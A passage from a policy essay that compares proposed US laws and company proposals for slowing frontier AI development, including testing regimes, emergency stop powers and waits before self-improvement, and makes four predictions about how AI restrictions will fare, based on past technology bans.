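| Sponsors | Two House Democrats and one House Republican | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
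| Stage | Discussion draft | Introduced on 3 December | Revised since its introduction in July |
| Who tests models | Government staff inside the companies | Independent organizations | Independent organizations |
| Release of a model | The commerce secretary can block it | Every advanced model needs approval | The government can block dangerous models |
| Binding federal standards | Yes | Approval depends on the regulator | No |

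The MONITOR Act is a licensing system. Sweden's permit system for computer files broke down because almost every office came to need a permit, but only a few companies build frontier models, so a small regulator could examine each model. The Act's cost is harder to predict. American licensing of nuclear plants shows that safety requirements can greatly raise costs even when no law bans the technology.

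The SAFE AI Act goes further because it covers the speed of development. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, could require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep people in charge of research. Hashim and colleagues think the center could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. The sponsors describe the emergency power to stop models as "targeted", for cases of serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

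That emergency power would take effect almost at once, but most of the act would do so only after 18 months. At the rates *The Closing Window* cites, the computing power needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of 5 to more than 400 in that time, so any threshold in the act could be out of date before anyone enforced it.

A fourth bill would direct the same office to track how far AI systems can develop their successors by themselves, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Unless the government can measure self-improvement, it can't enforce a limit on it.

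### Proposals from the companies and their critics

Dario Amodei wants to slow the use of AI to build better AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build and govern it. His proposed law includes outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a 60-to-90-day wait before a company may use a much stronger model to help build the next. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

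Suppose an American company leads its Chinese rivals by eight months. If it loses three months of that lead in each 90-day wait, the third wait puts it behind. This overstates the loss, because the company can keep working with its older models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) add in *How to pace the US frontier* that American limits would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy or steal. If that halved the loss from each wait, the company would still be ahead after five waits.

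Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the strongest AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making AI safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so a domestic slowdown won't be enough without an international agreement. Lifland would pause research immediately and use the time to negotiate. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a middle course in which companies could use at most 15% of their computing power for research on stronger models, and auditors would check how they use it. They estimate that this would delay runaway self-improvement by a year, which they think most likely isn't enough by itself.

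Companies have mixed motives when they propose their own rules. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating leaked. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes it as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Companies that want to go slower also need to know that their competitors will slow down too. A July bill would let companies agree to delay or limit the release of high-risk models if they give written notice (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026).

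OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future", according to Hashim and colleagues. Any such standard would need a way to measure how dangerous a model is. Biologists could count surviving bacteria when they relaxed the Asilomar rules, but nobody has an equally good way to measure a model's danger.

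The proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental work, also lacks a clear test for when it should end. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a prohibition until there was "broad scientific consensus" that companies could build superintelligence safely, and "strong public buy-in". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed it. Scientists set similar conditions for inherited gene editing in 2015, and eleven years later they still have no way to tell when society has agreed.

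Voters also seem to favor a slowdown. Hashim and colleagues report that a poll published by Transformer found voters want the next president to support one. But respondents give up nothing by saying so. Most voters in the Swiss canton of Graubünden kept voting against cars until they had lived with them during a trial. Americans already live with AI, so their support for a limit may depend on whether it takes away something they use.

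In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects that fast progress or repeated incidents will soon frighten governments into trying to control the speed of AI, and warns that they will choose a flawed method if nobody has prepared a better one. The history of nuclear power supports the part about incidents. Accidents prompted governments to act, and they adopted plans that organized opponents had already made.

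### Four predictions

If a government restricts AI to protect jobs, it will reserve particular tasks for people, and the rule will last only where customers can't buy the same work elsewhere. A ban on driverless taxis could last for decades. A ban on AI translation would send the work abroad within a few years. This prediction would be wrong if a country with open trade enforced a general ban on replacing workers with AI for five years. The licensed professions are the most likely to prove it wrong, because they have more political power than the weavers and cigar workers whose cases it is based on.

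If a regulator blocks an AI product over personal data or abusive images, and the supplier makes the changes the regulator demands, the block will end within three months. The bans on ChatGPT in Italy, DeepSeek downloads in South Korea and Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia all ended within that time. The underlying model will stay in use. A block that lasted six months after the supplier met the published demands would count against this prediction, as would an order to withdraw a model because of its training data.

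If the United States limits the training of frontier models for safety reasons and China does not agree to do the same, the United States will drop or greatly weaken the limit within about a year of a Chinese company releasing a clearly better model. Austria could refuse nuclear reactors for 48 years while its neighbors used them because those neighbors did not take its customers or threaten its army. The prediction would be wrong if a limit lasted two years after China took the lead, which could happen because officials are blamed for disasters they allowed but seldom for progress they prevented. The prediction would not apply if the two countries agreed to limit training, and the record has too few such agreements to estimate how long one would last.

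If a government bars a foreign company's AI because it distrusts the company's home government, the ban will last until the company has new owners or the two governments have a new relationship, whatever changes the company makes to its product. The exclusions of Huawei and the bans on using DeepSeek on official devices have followed this pattern so far. The prediction fails if a government that distrusts China lets its officials use DeepSeek's own service after the company has changed only its software and privacy terms.

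The privacy prediction has the strongest evidence, with four recent cases that concern AI. The safety prediction has the weakest, because no government has yet limited model training and then seen a rival overtake it.

### The objection that AI has no precedent

Many people would reject using past bans to predict what governments will do about AI, because nothing like AI has existed before. Erdil and Besiroglu say that few technologies, if any, have raised output tenfold, and that the nearest examples are early farming and the machines of the Industrial Revolution. The critics in Hatz's review point out that AI is software, that private companies lead its development, and that it changes faster than governments can respond. According to one work in that review, nuclear history happened only once, so nobody can tell which of its outcomes were luck.

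Someone who thinks AI has no precedent can't cite the Luddites to show that limits on AI will fail, or the Non-Proliferation Treaty to show that they will hold.

The predictions also don't need AI to resemble any single technology as a whole. A data center is like an enrichment plant in that inspectors can find it, and a file of weights is like PGP in that people can copy it. Hatz's main finding is that scholars use the nuclear comparison for several purposes that don't depend on close similarity. One is learning what won't work, and the differences help with that. For example, scholars who studied the international agency that inspects nuclear sites learned that it would make a poor model for AI, since inspectors can't track software as they track uranium, and several of them turned to controls on chips instead.

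The objection does hold against using the old bans to calculate how long a limit on AI training would last. The estimate that about half of them last thirty years isn't reliable for this purpose, because it combines bans as different as those on cars in the Alps and typewriters in Romania.

AI can also help develop its own successors, which no earlier technology could do. AI systems already do a growing share of AI research, and once they can do most of it, limits on human researchers will matter much less. Under every past ban, governments had time to notice that it was failing and decide what to do next. They may not have that time once AI does most of the research, because a country that breaks an agreement for a few months might gain a lead that its rivals can't close.
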